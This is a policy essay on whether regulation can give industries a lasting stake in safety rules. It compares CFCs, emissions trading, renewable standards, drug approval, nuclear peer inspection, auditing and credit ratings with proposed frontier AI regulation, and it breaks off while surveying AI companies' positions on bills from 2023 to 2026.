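DuPont's CFC patents expired in the 1940s, according to Smith, and DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had no influence on the company's decision to turn against CFCs. This contradicts the popular explanation that DuPont did so because its patents were running out. The lack of patents mattered indirectly, since other companies could make CFCs too and profits were thin. In 1985 DuPont had half the American market and 27 per cent of the world market, yet CFCs made up only about 2 per cent of its total sales.

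The replacements looked more profitable than CFCs. DuPont expected them to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs, and few companies had the money and skill to make them. But they would sell only if governments took CFCs off the market. The Cato Institute interprets DuPont's support for regulation as a way to raise rivals' costs.

This explanation fits DuPont's later conduct better than its first move. Smith finds that DuPont's research spending on substitutes, as a share of sales, stayed below half the company's average until after the treaty was signed. Falkner reports that this spending exceeded $30 million in 1988 and $45 million in 1989, and by 1993 DuPont had invested over $500 million in alternatives. DuPont therefore made most of the investments it could lose from a repeal after the treaty, as the theory of policy feedback predicts. In 1991 its executives were urging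 the American government to bring the deadline forward.

In 1986 DuPont had another reason to want a treaty. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for failing to act on CFCs. NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior* recounts that a settlement obliged the agency to decide on domestic production by 1986. Without a treaty, American companies might have faced a ban that their foreign competitors escaped, as they had with sprays. DuPont could therefore prefer the treaty to a stricter American law even if it expected to earn nothing from replacements.

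The scientific evidence best explains the timing of DuPont's decision, because the evidence changed during March 1988 while the company's commercial prospects hardly did. An executive later told Congress that nobody discussed the financial effects in the week of the decision. Maxwell and Briscoe find this explanation less convincing, because DuPont had been moving towards substitutes since 1986 and its officials knew that the panel's findings would bring earlier deadlines. The evidence also can't explain why DuPont acted before its European competitors, which had access to the same studies. France's Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations.

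Liability was probably the weakest motive. Maxwell and Briscoe don't list it among the causes, and a person with skin cancer could hardly prove which company's gas was responsible. DuPont's public promise may have put more pressure on the company than any lawsuit, since senators could quote it back.

DuPont may also have mattered less than this story suggests. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Sunstein (2007) argues that the United States accepted the ozone treaty and rejected the Kyoto climate treaty because of the costs and benefits it expected from each. But the expected cost of giving up CFCs depended on replacements. Falkner notes that governments never seriously considered looking for these themselves, so they relied on the same companies for the chemicals and for estimates of how soon they would be ready.

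### Who gains and who pays

*Self-Interest and Environmental Management* (Oye and Maxwell, 1994) uses environmental cases to explain why some regulations are more stable than others. In a Stiglerian situation, named after George Stigler, the regulated companies benefit from a rule and its costs are spread widely. The companies lobby for the rule, and nobody loses enough to oppose it strongly. In an Olsonian situation, named after the economist Mancur Olson, a few companies bear the costs and many people share the benefits. The rule is unstable because the companies organise better than the people who benefit. Oye and Maxwell suggest compensating these companies so that their incentives resemble those of companies in a Stiglerian situation.

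For the big chemical companies, the ozone treaty came close to George Stigler's view of regulation as serving the industry it regulates. Fewer than half a dozen major producers stood to gain, while the cost was spread over millions of buyers. If a $600 refrigerator contained $2 worth of CFCs, a replacement at ten times the price would add $18, or 3 per cent, which few buyers would notice. But small producers, especially in developing countries, lost because they couldn't compete in the new market.

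A law that only requires frontier developers to test their models is Olsonian. A law would be closer to the ozone case if, for example, it let hospitals buy only models that resisted manipulation, and just two developers knew how to make them. Those developers would then have a product whose sales depended on the law. The product has to exist or be within reach when the law passes, and DuPont already had a list of candidate chemicals in 1986. Maxwell and Briscoe thought climate policy would lack these favourable conditions, and AI policy may lack them too.

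### The next generation of chemicals

The ozone case supports the first three steps of the claim about policy design. A global limit created winners and losers, and DuPont, the leading winner, invested heavily and then lobbied for faster action. The evidence for the last two steps is more mixed, because the policies DuPont defended changed as its products did.

DuPont's first replacements for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) included hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which also destroy ozone, though less of it. DuPont hoped to use them to meet as much as 40 per cent of future demand for CFCs. When environmental groups asked for limits on HCFCs, a DuPont spokesman told Congress to be sceptical of claims that other technologies were ready. Congress adopted limits anyway, including an eventual ban on the most widely used HCFC. Electronics companies had switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based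 solutions or not cleaning them at all, so DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business.

Falkner writes that the American and European positions nearly reversed. The Europeans, who had resisted strict limits on CFCs in the 1980s, now mostly campaigned for an early end to certain HCFCs, and the Americans wanted more time. Britain's ICI had moved more decisively into hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but warm the climate, while DuPont was expanding in both HCFCs and HFCs.

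The pattern continued after DuPont spun off its coolant business as Chemours in 2015. Chemours had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in a newer group of coolants, and The Intercept (2018) reports that it sought the EPA's help to promote them and hold off more environmentally friendly options. Yet Courthouse News describes wide business support for the December 2020 law that let the EPA phase down HFCs. By then, industry had supported replacing harmful coolants, in some form, for more than thirty years and through several changes of government.

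A company's support for rules that favor its newest product helps the public when that product is safer than its last one, but does harm when someone else has a safer product still. The ozone rules kept improving because scientists outside the companies kept measuring the damage and governments could ban a chemical that its maker still wanted to sell. If an AI regime relied on one developer's safety method, regulators would likewise need to be able to replace that method even if the developer objected.

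### Pollution permits and their holders

By 2007 DuPont had co-founded a business coalition that wanted a mandatory, market-based programme to cut greenhouse gases. Such programmes usually use emissions trading, in which a government caps total emissions and companies trade permits that each allow one ton of emissions.

How the government hands out emissions permits strongly affects who supports the system. Keohane, Revesz and Stavins (1997) observe that governments which adopted market-based tools nearly always gave tradeable permits to existing polluters for free, instead of auctioning them or taxing pollution. Suppose a power company emits a million tons a year, a permit for one ton costs $20, and the cap raises electricity prices enough to bring the company an extra $15 million a year. The company loses $5 million a year if it has to buy its permits, but gains $15 million if it gets them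 free. The cap is equally strict in both cases, but free permits give the company a financial reason to support it.

Free permits also give their owner an asset that the government can make worthless. The United States began trading permits for sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain, in 1995. Power companies built up reserves of unused permits, and brokers earned commissions trading them. The price stayed under $200 a ton for most of the first decade, then peaked at around $1,600 in 2005. A court later rejected the EPA's plan to tighten the system, after North Carolina and several power companies sued. The agency's next plan relied on new permits, and by 2012 the old ones sold for less than a dollar.

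The permit holders could not prevent this, although Congress had not repealed the programme. The permits were not property under the 1990 law that created them, so the government owed the holders nothing. The environmental result was much better, with sulphur dioxide emissions from the power plants in the programme falling by about two-thirds between 1990 and 2010. These reductions outlasted the permit market and any political support the permits had created. Trading was only one cause of the reductions, because cheaper rail transport made low-sulphur coal more attractive and other regulations also forced cuts.

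Europe's carbon market had a worse start but has lasted. Governments gave out too many free permits in 2005, and the price fell from about €30 in April 2006 to almost nothing the next year. After the financial crisis it sank again, to below €5 in 2013. That year the European Commission wanted to hold back permits to raise the price. Supporters included the large energy companies Shell and E.ON, while much of heavy industry opposed the plan. The plan passed, later reforms withdrew more permits, and the price briefly exceeded €100 in 2023. By 2024 emissions from the power plants and factories in the system were roughly half their 2005 level, though recessions and subsidies for renewable energy contributed to the fall.

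Shell and E.ON come close to showing lasting support, since they asked for a tighter market when it was weak. Traders and advisers in emissions trading have a narrower interest. An exchange that charges a fee on every trade can prosper under a loose cap as long as people keep trading, and a broker may earn more from an unstable price than from a high one. Emissions trading therefore supports the claim that policy design gives industry a stake in the rules, but that stake did not protect the American market, and in Europe it became worth defending again only because governments restored the scarcity of allowances. Giving current AI developers free approval might similarly win their consent to a new law without giving them a reason to want strict tests.

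### Clean energy coalitions that won and lost

In *Winning Coalitions for Climate Policy* (2015), Jonas Meckling and three colleagues argue that governments should support green industries first and introduce a carbon price later. In a passage quoted by Grist, they argue that economic benefits support effective policymaking in a way that penalties on polluters do not. They favour measures that give large benefits to a few well-organised firms, according to the University of California, Berkeley's announcement of the paper. Two examples are the feed-in tariff, which typically guarantees a price for renewable electricity, and the renewable portfolio standard, which requires utilities to get a set share of their electricity from renewable sources.

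In *Short Circuiting Policy* (2020), the political scientist Leah Stokes studied what happened to such standards in Texas, Kansas, Arizona and Ohio, and reached a gloomier conclusion. Utilities often failed to resist the early laws. In Texas the standard passed in 1999 as part of a large bill that opened the electricity market to competition. According to *Politics in the U.S. energy transition* (Stokes and Breetz, 2018), private utilities were preoccupied with market rules and who would pay for their old plants. Environmental groups got the renewable requirement into the bill by allying with companies that wanted competition.

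Stokes calls this early confusion the "fog of enactment". Once companies could see what the standards did, electric utilities and conservative groups organised against them across state lines, according to *Peering Through "The Fog of Enactment"*, the Breakthrough Institute's review of the book. Texas passed a more ambitious law in 2005 that should have made it a leader in solar power. But Stokes says in UC Santa Barbara's *Power Plays* that the fossil fuel industry made the wording more ambiguous, then argued that the solar requirement wasn't binding. Solar power in Texas took another decade to recover.

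Ohio went further in 2019, when it weakened its renewable standard, ended its energy efficiency standard and made electricity customers subsidise two nuclear plants and two coal plants. The utility FirstEnergy later admitted paying about $60 million to a group controlled by the Speaker of the state's House of Representatives, and a jury convicted him of racketeering in 2023. A clean energy company that lobbied honestly would have had trouble matching that influence.

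Kansas shows how a supporter can give up a law without being defeated outright. Stokes's earlier doctoral thesis, *Power politics* (2015), counted Kansas among the states that had resisted attempts at repeal. Later in 2015, the state made its renewable energy standard voluntary. The wind industry accepted the change, and in return legislators dropped a proposed tax on wind power. Kansas utilities had already met the target, so the standard was no longer bringing wind companies much new business, and the tax would have hurt them more than losing the standard.

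Meckling and Stokes disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Meckling's group found that coalitions for cutting emissions strengthen as green industries grow. Stokes argues that repeal attempts are more likely to succeed when opponents are more numerous, more profitable or better connected than supporters. A wind industry can therefore double in size and still lose to utilities that remain much richer. The federal tax credit for wind power lasted longer than many state standards, perhaps because it paid wind companies without requiring utilities to do anything. Even so, Congress repeatedly let the credit expire before renewing it, and wind construction went through booms and busts.

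The Breakthrough Institute objects that Stokes divides the companies too neatly into friends and enemies of clean energy. Some utilities supported clean energy standards because the standards helped their struggling nuclear plants, and others set voluntary targets stricter than their state required. These exceptions suggest that utilities respond to who owns the clean power. An American utility with regulated prices earns a return on plants it builds, but usually passes on the cost of power it buys without earning a return. If it closes a coal plant that earns $50 million a year and buys wind power from another company, it loses that $50 million. If it can build its own wind farm and earn the same return, it has much less reason to oppose the switch. DuPont was similarly able to profit from the switch away from CFCs because it could make both CFCs and their replacements.

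State renewable laws support the first three steps in the claim, since they created firms that invested and lobbied, but the fourth step failed or nearly failed in all four of Stokes's states. Success depended on supporters becoming strong enough before opponents noticed the threat, or on opponents sharing in the new business. Legislators writing AI laws can't count on the inattention that helped in Texas. Frontier developers employ many people who understand the technology better than legislators do, and their lobbyists already read draft bills closely. A law that let developers earn money from safer models would be more likely to work than one that relied on evaluators growing stronger than the developers.

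### What a recent comparison leaves out

A 2026 article in the energy and environmental policy magazine Resources applies lessons from energy and climate policy to AI. It argues that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies strong rules, and that AI could bring catastrophic risks within several years, whereas the greatest dangers from climate change are decades away or more. If so, there may not be time for AI companies to change their minds as slowly as DuPont did. DuPont came to support a worldwide limit on CFCs twelve years after the first warning about them, when the ozone hole had already opened.

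Most of the article's advice concerns communities and workers. It reports that local opposition has halted or delayed about $156 billion of possible investment in American data centres. Oil and gas companies keep local support by providing jobs, payments to landowners and money for schools. The article recommends that AI developers offer local benefits too. It also proposes investing part of the AI industry's profits in a permanent public fund, like those of Norway and Alaska.

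These measures would create a coalition for AI rather than for AI safety. A town that expects to pay its teachers with taxes from a data centre has a reason to oppose a rule that would slow the centre's construction. A national fund could have the same effect on a much larger scale, because every citizen would lose a little if regulation reduced AI profits. To build support for a safety regime, the payments would have to depend on that regime. A state could, for example, offer a data-centre tax break only to developers whose models had passed an outside evaluation, and end the break if the evaluation requirement were repealed. Both the developers and the towns that hoped to attract them would then have a reason to defend the requirement.

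## What drugs, nuclear power, auditing and credit ratings show

A tax break that depended on an outside evaluation would make the evaluator a gatekeeper, whose approval a company needs to do business. Drug makers, nuclear operators, listed companies and bond issuers have dealt with gatekeepers for decades. Each arrangement won lasting support from at least part of the industry, but in credit rating that support did little to improve the quality of the ratings.

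### Drug approval as a credential

In 1937 the American company S.E. Massengill began selling a liquid medicine for strep throat. The company had tested the medicine's flavour, appearance and smell, but not its toxicity. The medicine contained a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to approve AI models much as the United States approves aircraft, recounts how Congress then tightened drug regulation. In 1938 Congress required companies to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress also required evidence that new drugs worked.

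These rules cost drug makers a great deal, but they also make drugs easier to sell. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009), in *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, model a company and a regulator that are both unsure how good a product is. The regulator sets a higher bar than the company would. Suppose the evidence so far amounts to two successes in five trials, so the product's expected quality is 2/5, or 0.40, and the regulator requires 0.42. Without the regulator, the company would start selling at once. With it, the company has to run another test. A success raises the estimate to 3/6, or 0.50, and the regulator approves the product. A failure lowers it to 2/6, or 0.33, and the company must test again or give up. (This version leaves out the company's private knowledge of its product, which the full model includes.)

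Buyers then know more about the products on sale. In the model, this leads them to buy more, even if approval hardly improves the products, and to switch more readily to better ones. As Carpenter (2009) put it in a set of slides, regulation "also makes a market". The model suggests that companies can gain from an approval regime that does little for safety. It doesn't show that every industry needs an FDA, because it has only one company and omits some of the costs of regulation.

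Drug makers have defended the FDA's approval system when others threatened it. In April 2023 a federal judge in Texas suspended the agency's approval of the abortion drug mifepristone, more than 20 years after it was granted. Hundreds of drug and biotechnology executives signed an open letter supporting the FDA's authority, although few of their companies had anything to do with mifepristone. If a judge could undo an old approval, every other approval was worth less. This is close to what the claim about policy design predicts, and it happened 85 years after Congress created the approval system.

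Companies also pay for the reviews through user fees, which Congress introduced in 1992 and has renewed every five years. The fee for a new drug application was about $4.3 million in 2025. A drug that earns $500 million a year in profit earns nearly $1.4 million a day, so approval four days sooner would more than cover the fee. *Certified Safe* reports that the median review took 32.5 months in 1980 and 11 months in 2022, though fees were only one of the changes in that period.

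The fees give the industry some power over its regulator. According to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the FDA must regularly submit its budgets to the companies that pay the fees, which risks giving those companies leverage. The fees also expire unless Congress renews them, so the agency has to negotiate its funding with the industry every five years. Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, although FDA staff disputed the data. An AI regulator that relied on fees could gain similarly loyal supporters, but they would mostly want it to work quickly.

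### Where an "FDA for AI" would fit

*Certified Safe* draws on a paper by Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, *An FDA for AI?* (2024), which considers how well drug-style approval would suit frontier AI. Part of the approach carries over. If the regulator demands stronger evidence than a developer would, the developer has a reason to test more and to follow the regulator's methods.

Carpenter and Ezell also see serious difficulties. One is that nobody has a complete list of what a safe AI model must be unable to do, so a developer could pass every test and still release a dangerous model. Another is that the number of firms could become "so large as to defy manageability". *Certified Safe* treats this as a minor problem because few companies can afford to train frontier models. But it also cites a projection that training a model as capable as one that cost over $150 million in 2024 would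 cost $1 million by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030. If the regulator kept the same threshold for danger, it would soon have to review models from thousands of organisations.

The AI Now Institute would apply FDA-style rules mainly to particular uses of AI, such as a program that reads medical scans. A regulator can test whether such a program does what its developer says it is for, safely and well, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose to test against. *Certified Safe* objects that some dangers arise before anyone builds an application. A foreign government could steal a newly trained model, or its developer could use it recklessly inside the company. The paper also argues, citing Carpenter and Ezell, that regulators of particular uses can't see enough of the underlying model.

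The choice affects who would defend the law. Approval of medical AI would give the companies that sell it to hospitals a stake in the law, and they might form a coalition much like the drug industry's. But a frontier developer might not care about those approvals, and the regime would not cover the most serious dangers. Even the companies with approvals might struggle to profit from them. The AI Now Institute points out that doctors can refuse to prescribe a drug they doubt and insurers can refuse to pay for it, and that AI has few buyers or intermediaries who play this role.

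### Nuclear operators as hostages of one another

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of that year, the companies that ran American nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. Political scientist Joseph Rees describes INPO as a surprising success of self-regulation in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). As his title suggests, the companies had a shared interest in safety because an accident at the worst plant could ruin the owners of the best. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences likewise expects a serious accident anywhere to affect the prospects for nuclear power everywhere. *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics Post Fukushima* finds that every major accident led to stricter requirements and higher costs.

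Suppose there are 50 plant operators, and an accident at one would cost each of the others $2 billion. If better training at a careless plant cuts its yearly chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points, each of the other 49 operators gains $2 million a year on average. That is too little for one operator to take on reforming another. But together they gain $98 million a year, which would pay for a sizeable inspection body.

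INPO sends teams that include experienced staff from other companies to grade each plant. The grades affect what the plant pays for insurance and go to the operators' chief executives, who see how they compare with their peers. The teams look at management as well as equipment. *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, also from the academy, notes that Rees sorted most of the official inquiry's recommendations into management involvement, normative systems, learning from experience and professionalism. A government inspector would have trouble writing a rule about professionalism, but someone who has run a control room can often tell when a crew lacks it.

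American plants raised their output from about 56 per cent of the maximum possible in 1980 to about 90 per cent by 2002, partly because they broke down less often. This made them more profitable, so operators had a reason to follow INPO's advice even when nobody was worried about accidents. The industry has kept INPO going for more than 45 years. INPO's contribution to the improvement is harder to determine because the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its rules after 1979.

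INPO's peer pressure also depended on the NRC's power to close plants. For years INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had slept in the control room. INPO then told the directors of the company that owned the plant that its management was to blame, and the company's top two executives left the next year. Even together, INPO and the NRC missed corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid.

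The operators' support for INPO did not protect strict government enforcement. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits anti-nuclear campaigners with starting the industry's safety culture and says a Republican Congress targeted the tougher rules in the 1990s. Private inspection can also make government inspection look unnecessary. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) mentions proposals to limit this risk in AI by having private auditors check developers' management and security while a public body runs the most safety-critical tests.

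Nuclear operators could help each other more easily than AI developers can. In 1979 most of them were local monopolies that did not compete for customers, so an operator lost nothing by showing another how to run a reactor better. An AI developer that let a competitor's staff inspect its models would reveal commercial secrets, and antitrust law might forbid some of the cooperation.

### The guaranteed market for audits

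Before 1933, American companies generally chose whether to hire an outside auditor. That year, Congress was writing a law to protect investors after the stock market crash and considered having the government check companies' accounts. Arthur Carter, who led the New York accountants' society, told a Senate committee that private accountants should do this instead. He answered "Our conscience" when a senator asked who would audit the accountants.

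The Securities Acts of 1933 and 1934 gave accountants a market that has lasted more than 90 years. Companies that sold shares to the public had to publish accounts certified by an independent accountant, whom they chose and paid. In *Strengthening Auditor Independence*, O'Connor (2006) argues that this legal requirement created the problem of auditor independence. A company that hires an auditor voluntarily, perhaps to reassure a bank, wants an audit that the bank will trust, while one that hires an auditor because the law requires it may want only the auditor's signature.

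For a long time the arrangement seemed to work very well. Sargent (1959) told accountants that investors accepted certified accounts "practically without question", and credited the profession's cooperation. According to *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* (2021), most of the investment industry had resisted the creation of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforced the law. Under its first chairman, however, most securities professionals concluded that they could live with it. Support for securities regulation also survived many changes of government. Richard Nixon attacked the SEC's "heavy-handed" rules in his 1968 campaign but then left its powers alone. Later Republican presidents accepted it too, even when they wanted to abolish other agencies.

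Accountants defended companies' duty to be audited more readily than they defended honest audits. The PCAOB's *Remarks to the Council of Institutional Investors Informal Accounting and Auditing Group* says that similar accounting and audit failures occurred in the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s, while the profession regulated itself. Auditing fell from 70 per cent of the major firms' revenue in 1977 to 30 per cent in 2000, as they sold more consulting to the companies they audited. In 2000 the SEC proposed strict limits on such consulting. Three of the five largest firms, including Arthur Andersen, fought the plan, and the SEC settled for weaker limits. Ernst & Young came to support the plan after selling its consulting business earlier that year, as the theory would predict.

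Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an energy company that hid large debts. In 2000 Enron paid it $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Andersen, which had destroyed documents about the audit, collapsed the next year. After another large fraud emerged at the telephone company WorldCom, the Senate passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act by 99 to 0. The Act banned auditors from selling many other services to their audit clients. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors and can punish them. The accounting firm EY (2017) calls the end of self-regulation perhaps the law's most dramatic change for the profession.

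It took nearly 70 years and a scandal for auditors to get an independent regulator, but the profession adapted quickly once Congress acted. The Center for Audit Quality's *SOX* (2021) credits the law with strengthening audits, though the Center is the audit industry's own association and has an interest in saying so. In 2023, inspectors from the regulator, the PCAOB, found that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinion in 46 per cent of the audits reviewed, although the PCAOB chooses many of those audits because they look risky.

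Companies have had some success in reducing the audit work they must pay for. Section 404(b) of the Act requires auditors to examine a company's internal financial controls. Congress exempted the smallest listed companies in 2010 and many newly listed ones in 2012. Cunningham (2025) told a House subcommittee that the section was overdue for reassessment. Two attempts to eliminate the PCAOB as a separate body failed. Williams describes a proposal in one of President Trump's budgets to merge it into the SEC, and in 2025 the House voted to abolish it as part of a larger bill.

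*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a non-profit that could revoke accreditation and would need government approval for its standards. The history of accounting is a reason to create it when audits become mandatory. Auditors with a guaranteed market may accept supervision only after a disaster, and an AI disaster could be much worse than Enron.

### How credit ratings became compulsory

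John Moody began publishing letter grades for bonds in 1909 to show investors how likely a borrower was to default. Investors bought the grades because they found them useful. In 1936 an American bank regulator told banks to hold only bonds rated safe in "recognized rating manuals". The economist White (2009) writes that this gave the publishers' opinions "the force of law". The Mercatus Center notes that insurance and pension regulators later followed.

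In 1975 the SEC changed its rules to let securities firms hold less capital against bonds with good ratings from a "nationally recognized" agency. *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis*, which uses SEC archives, finds that the commission's staff had privately doubted the ratings and suggested relying on bonds' market prices instead. The staff also argued over whether to endorse agencies that were paid by the companies they rated. In March 1976 the SEC indicated in a letter that the nationally recognized agencies were Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch.

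Official recognition created demand for ratings regardless of their accuracy. Suppose a company wants to borrow $1 billion, and many banks and insurers are allowed to buy its bonds only if the bonds have a high rating. If access to those buyers lowers its interest rate by half a percentage point, the rating saves it $5 million a year. The company would pay $1 million for the rating even if every investor thought it worthless as a measure of risk.

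The same rule kept competitors out. Before the 2008 crisis there were about 150 rating agencies, but the SEC had recognised only 10, and it did not publish its criteria until Congress forced it to in 2006. White (2007) pointed out that nobody could tell whether the recognised agencies would pass a market test, because the law required investors to heed them.

Scholars disagree about how much the 1975 rule mattered. Frank Partnoy argues that it turned the agencies into a cartel that could keep its customers even if its ratings lost nearly all their value as information. Richard Sylla considers the rule a minor detail and stresses the useful work of the agencies' analysts, whose numbers grew after the agencies started charging bond issuers instead of investors. The Cato Institute (2002) thinks the agencies started charging issuers probably mainly because cheap photocopying let investors share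 a report without paying for it. Partnoy better explains the agencies' security, because research shows that an agency quickly gains influence over companies' borrowing costs when the SEC recognises it. But the rule can't explain why investors had trusted Moody's for decades before 1975.

The failures came in 2008, after the agencies had given top ratings to many securities built from risky home loans. Of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006, 83 per cent later lost that rating. The regime was meant to keep financial firms safe, but it had encouraged them to hold the same dangerous assets.

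In 2010 Congress told regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules, and created an office in the SEC to supervise the rating agencies. White (2014), in *Regulating the Credit Rating Agencies*, wanted less of that supervision and had earlier urged Congress to let market forces decide which agencies survived. The SEC removed ratings from its capital rule at the end of 2013. Even so, *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* put the three big agencies' combined market share at about 85 per cent in 2021. Investment funds had written ratings into their own policies and contracts, and issuers still needed ratings that those funds would accept.

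The rating agencies' privilege lasted for 35 years with little public campaigning, because few people outside finance knew about it and other regulators had copied it into their own rules. An AI law that named approved evaluators could become entrenched in the same way. Banks, insurers and public buyers might all require a certificate from an approved evaluator, and replacing a poor evaluator would then mean changing hundreds of rules and contracts.

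### What carries over to AI

The entries below are rough judgements. "Firms" means those that the rule binds or, for audits and ratings, the gatekeepers.

| | Firms | Is the harm measurable? | Substitute or standard | Pace of change | Does one firm's accident hurt all? | Foreign competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | A few large producers | Yes, in the atmosphere | Substitutes within reach | Decades | No | Strong until the treaty |
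| Emissions trading | Hundreds or thousands | Yes, at the chimney | Cleaner fuels and equipment | Decades | No | Strong in heavy industry |
| Renewable standards | Each state's utilities | Yes, by counting clean power | Wind and solar | Years | No | Little |
| Drugs | Hundreds of makers | Mostly, in trials | Accepted trial methods | About a decade per drug | Partly | Strong, but foreign makers need approval too |
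| Nuclear power | Dozens of operators | Accidents are rare, but warning signs are common | Engineering standards | Decades | Yes | Almost none |
| Auditing | Four dominant firms | Often only after a collapse | Accounting standards | Slow | Partly | Little |
| Credit ratings | Three dominant agencies | Only after many defaults | Market prices | Slow, until new mortgage products | Partly | Little |
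| Frontier AI | A handful now, perhaps many later | Poorly, for catastrophes | Tests, but no agreed standard | Months | Probably | Strong |

The first step of the claim, that a regime's design decides who gains and who loses, may not hold for AI because training is getting cheaper. In 1962, Congress could be fairly sure which companies would still be making drugs ten years later, but a fixed threshold for AI models might cover five large developers when the law passes and hundreds of small ones three years later. These small developers would gain little from the regime and might campaign to end it.

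The second step, in which early movers acquire a stake, is harder in AI because the technology develops so quickly. Suppose approval adds $100 million a year to the profit from a product. For a drug with ten years of protected sales left, repealing the approval requirement would cost the maker $1 billion, ignoring discounting. For an AI model that a better one replaces after eight months, repeal would cost the developer about $67 million. The developer could count the value of approval for all its future models too, but it can't be sure that they will pass. A licence for the whole company would hold its value for longer, as would a record like a nuclear plant's INPO grades.

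The third step requires companies to put effort into the regime. Nuclear operators did so because an accident at one affected them all. The same may be true of AI developers, as the restrictions on both Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026 suggested. But AI developers also compete for the same customers, so an accident at one could increase sales at the others. If a developer expected to lose $300 million from tighter rules after a rival's accident and to gain $400 million in sales, it would have no financial reason to help prevent the accident. A few developers that dominate the market would have more to lose from a general backlash and fewer customers to win from one another.

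Foreign competition is the main threat to the fourth step, that industry's backing lasts. A foreign company can't legally sell a new drug in the United States without FDA approval, and almost nobody imports electricity from another continent. An American AI law could likewise cover foreign developers that sell models in the country, but it would struggle to stop people from downloading an open-weight model. If such models became nearly as good as the approved ones, developers under the regime would find it more costly every year and resent it, much as American CFC makers resented a ban on CFC sprays that didn't apply to their European competitors.

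For the fifth step, that the regime reduces risk, the most important difference is how well anyone can measure the harm. If a drug seriously injures one patient in 1,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such injury. Three thousand ordinary conversations with an AI model reveal much less about its risks, because a criminal will search for an unusual request that gets past its safeguards. The AI industry could therefore end up defending evaluators that are no better than the rating agencies were, and the evaluators and their clients might not know it.

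Nuclear power offers a partial solution, since inspectors can learn from unplanned shutdowns and minor leaks without waiting for a meltdown. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes proposals to collect reports of AI accidents and near misses for the same reason. A regulator could compare those reports with what each evaluator had predicted, and withdraw recognition from evaluators that kept missing problems. This would require developers to report embarrassing incidents, so the law would need to punish concealment more heavily than the incidents themselves.

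## What AI companies backed and opposed, 2023 to 2026

AI companies have had about three and a half years to take positions on safety rules, most of which were bills rather than laws. American nuclear operators, by comparison, have backed their own inspectors for more than 45 years. The AI companies' record shows which of them wanted regulation and on what terms, but it is too short to show which will defend a regime for long.

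The table grades each position by how much it committed the company. Grade 1 is a general statement or a voluntary promise. Grade 2 is a position on a specific text, such as a letter about a bill. Grade 3 is political spending. "Partly" marks support that covered only some of the text or came with conditions, and a dash means the company has no known position of its own.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft | xAI |
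|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for powerful models, May–June 2023 | For (1) | – | Preferred existing agencies (1) | – | For (1) | Not yet launched |
| California's SB 1047, August 2024 | Against (2) | Partly for (2) | Against unless amended (2) | Concerns (2) | – | For (2) |
| Ban on state AI laws, mid-2025 | For preemption (1) | Against (2) | For (2) | For (2) | For (2) | – |
| EU code of practice, July–August 2025 | Signed (2) | Signed (2) | Signed (2) | Refused (2) | Signed (2) | Partly: safety chapter only (2) |
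| California's SB 53, August–September 2025 | Against (2) | For (2) | – | Partly for, after it passed (1) | – | – |
| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | For, at signing (1) | For, at signing (1) | – | – | – | – |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Own blueprint (1) | Own framework (1) | – | – | – | – |
| FRONTIER Act, from July 2026 | Partly for: audits (2) | Own draft bill (2) | – | – | – | – |
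| California's verification laws, September 2026 | Own proposal in October (1) | Own proposal in October (1) | – | – | – | – |
| Massachusetts evaluation proposal, 2026 | Apparently against (2) | Apparently for (2) | Apparently against (2) | – | – | – |
| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Signed (1) | Signed (1) | Signed (1) | Signed (1) | Not a signatory | Signed (1) |
| Election money, 2025–26 | Its president funded Leading the Future (3) | Funded Public First Action (3) | – | Own committees (3) | – | Musk's general political giving |

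### Licences in principle, letters against a bill

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities". Microsoft, then OpenAI's main investor, published a similar proposal nine days later. Google preferred to leave AI to existing agencies. Altman's proposal committed OpenAI to very little because it included no legislative text. By May 2025 he had abandoned it, telling another Senate hearing that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

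California's SB 1047 was the first bill that forced the companies to take a position. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed it in an August 2024 letter, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier safety. Google registered its position as "Oppose Unless Amended," and Meta listed its concerns.

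Anthropic offered to support SB 1047 if legislators changed it. After they made many of the changes it wanted, the company wrote to the governor that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, said California should probably pass the bill. More than 100 current and former employees of the leading AI companies said the same, some of them contradicting their employers.

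### State laws and the attempt to stop them

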